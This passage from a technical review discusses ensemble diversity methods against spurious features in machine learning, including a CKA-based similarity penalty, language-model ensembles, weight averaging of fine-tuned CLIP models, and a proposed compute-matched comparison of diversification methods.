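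The same method barely improved on random seeds when tried on a larger problem. Yunis trained ensembles of ten small ResNets on ImageNet images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, then fitted linear probes on CIFAR-100. The ensemble with different random seeds scored 29.8%, and the one with blocked directions scored 30.4%. A single network four times as wide, with more parameters and more training compute than either ensemble, scored 25.1%. The networks with blocked directions were no more varied internally than those with different seeds. They had probably learned the same features again in a different arrangement, which is also why pushing weights apart is unreliable.

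Yunis therefore penalized similarity between the networks' features directly, using a measure called centred kernel alignment (CKA). For a batch of images, let $K_{ij}$ be the dot product of one network's features for images $i$ and $j$, after subtracting the mean, and let $L_{ij}$ be the same for another network. Then

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{ij} K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij}K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{ij}L_{ij}^2}}.$$

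CKA is 1 if both networks represent the same images as similar to the same degree. Rearranging a network's features doesn't change CKA, so it can't be used to lower the penalty. For example, four pictures could show every combination of two kinds of bird and two backgrounds. A network that represents only the bird would group the pictures by bird, and one that represents only the background would group them by background, so their CKA would be 0.

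With this penalty, the ensemble scored 35.7% on CIFAR-100, nearly six points better than random seeds. This is the clearest evidence here that deliberate diversity can improve on random seeds at ImageNet scale, although the networks are small and the gain is on new classes. The CKA penalty might help less when a shortcut predicts the label perfectly. If every waterbird in the batch is on water and every landbird is on land, a two-valued bird feature and a two-valued background feature would group the pictures identically. Their CKA would then be 1, so the penalty would not favour using both.

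Yunis trained ensembles of six small transformer language models on simple stories and tested them on Simple English Wikipedia. No diversity method clearly improved on random seeds. The random-seed ensemble did better on Wikipedia than one model three times as wide, which required similar compute, but slightly worse on stories. The table gives cross-entropy on Wikipedia (lower is better).

| Ensemble | Cross-entropy |
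|---|---|
| Random seeds | 7.68 |
| CKA penalty, best of five versions | 7.69 |
| Penalty for similar predictions, best of three versions | 7.66 |
| More weight on tokens that earlier models got wrong, best of two versions | 7.65 |
| More weight on tokens where earlier models were uncertain, best of two versions | 7.65 |

These differences are about as large as the variation between runs. The CKA penalty made the models' features less similar, but the gradients of the prediction task stayed as similar as before. Yunis takes this as evidence that the models changed how they stored information without changing what they predicted. The explanation in the thesis is that a language model needs much more of its capacity for its task than an image classifier does, so it has less room for a really different solution.

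This test isn't very sensitive, though, because all of the models predicted Wikipedia badly. A cross-entropy of 7.68 is roughly the uncertainty of a uniform choice among 2,200 tokens. The failure doesn't rule out a benefit for large language models, but the thesis doesn't demonstrate one.

### Combining models that make different mistakes

So far, we have discussed diversity as a way to find the core feature. In *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023) argue that diversity can also help when every model still relies on shortcuts, as long as the shortcuts differ.

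WiSE-FT averages the weights of a pretrained CLIP model with those of the same model after fine-tuning on ImageNet. On five variants of ImageNet, the averaged model correctly classified many images that both the pretrained and fine-tuned models got wrong. Choosing the better of the two models for each image could not have produced those correct answers.

In their example, two models classify images of dogs, cows and camels. Both use the animal's shape, but one also uses the background and the other the fur. In training, cows stand on grass and camels have brown fur. The test image shows a dog with brown fur on grass.

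| Model | Dog | Cow | Camel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and background | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Shape and fur | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The two models wrongly favour different classes, but the shape gives both some evidence for "dog", so "dog" gets the highest score after averaging. This doesn't require either model to stop using its shortcut, or anyone to identify the shortcuts.

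The models also need similar levels of confidence. If the background model's scores were three times as large, the averages would be 0.8 for dog, 0.9 for cow and 0.3 for camel, and the answer would be wrong again. Lin and colleagues found that fine-tuned CLIP is similarly overconfident on the shifted images. Fine-tuning with methods that prevent overconfidence raised the averaged model's accuracy on the five variants by about 1.9 points.

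This kind of diversity is less useful on the group benchmarks because they have only two classes, so all wrong votes on an image go to the same class. In UrbanCars, suppose one model relies on the background and another on the object beside the car. Averaging the models can correct an error if only one of these cues is misleading, but not if both are, as is usually the case in the worst group. Lin and colleagues' theory assumes that a shortcut points to a random class when it fails, and that different shortcuts fail independently. Variants of ImageNet with hundreds of classes probably fit these assumptions much better than UrbanCars does.

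Averaging weights also requires models that started from the same pretrained weights. *Pre-training under infinite compute* found that averaging the weights of separately pretrained language models produced a model that scored close to chance on benchmarks. When the models had continued training from the same pretrained weights, averaging did slightly better than combining their outputs. So someone with one pretrained model can fine-tune it several times and average the weights, but has to combine models from different pretraining runs through their outputs or features, as Zhang and Bottou did.

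### Isolating the value of diversification

Izmailov and colleagues proposed a test for diversification methods. A good version of it would start every method from the same pretrained weights, give each the same total compute, and then apply DFR to the resulting features.

The comparison would need at least three conditions with equal total compute: one long ERM run, several ERM runs with different seeds, and several diversified runs. Without the ERM runs with different seeds, a gain from diversification could come from having more than one network. In Zhang and Bottou's experiments, using four networks added nearly nine points on iNaturalist. Without equal compute, the gain could come from longer training.

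Chen and colleagues came close to this test. They used the same architecture and number of steps for every method, applied DFR to each, and found gains of 0 to 1.6 points. But they compared FeAT with a single ERM run instead of several runs with different seeds, and didn't vary the strength of the shortcut. Yunis compared diversified networks with networks trained from different seeds and found a gain of nearly six points, but trained every network from random weights and tested them on new classes instead of on a shortcut.

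The result would depend largely on the dataset. On Waterbirds, the frozen ConvNeXt already reaches 94.0% accuracy with DFR, so even a perfect diversification method could add only six points. Chest X-rays, satellite images and MultiNLI leave much more room. Removing the exceptions from the training data in some runs would also be important. Without them, ordinary training does little to improve a pretrained network's poor representation of the core feature, while a diversity penalty or a disagreement loss would push the network to improve it.
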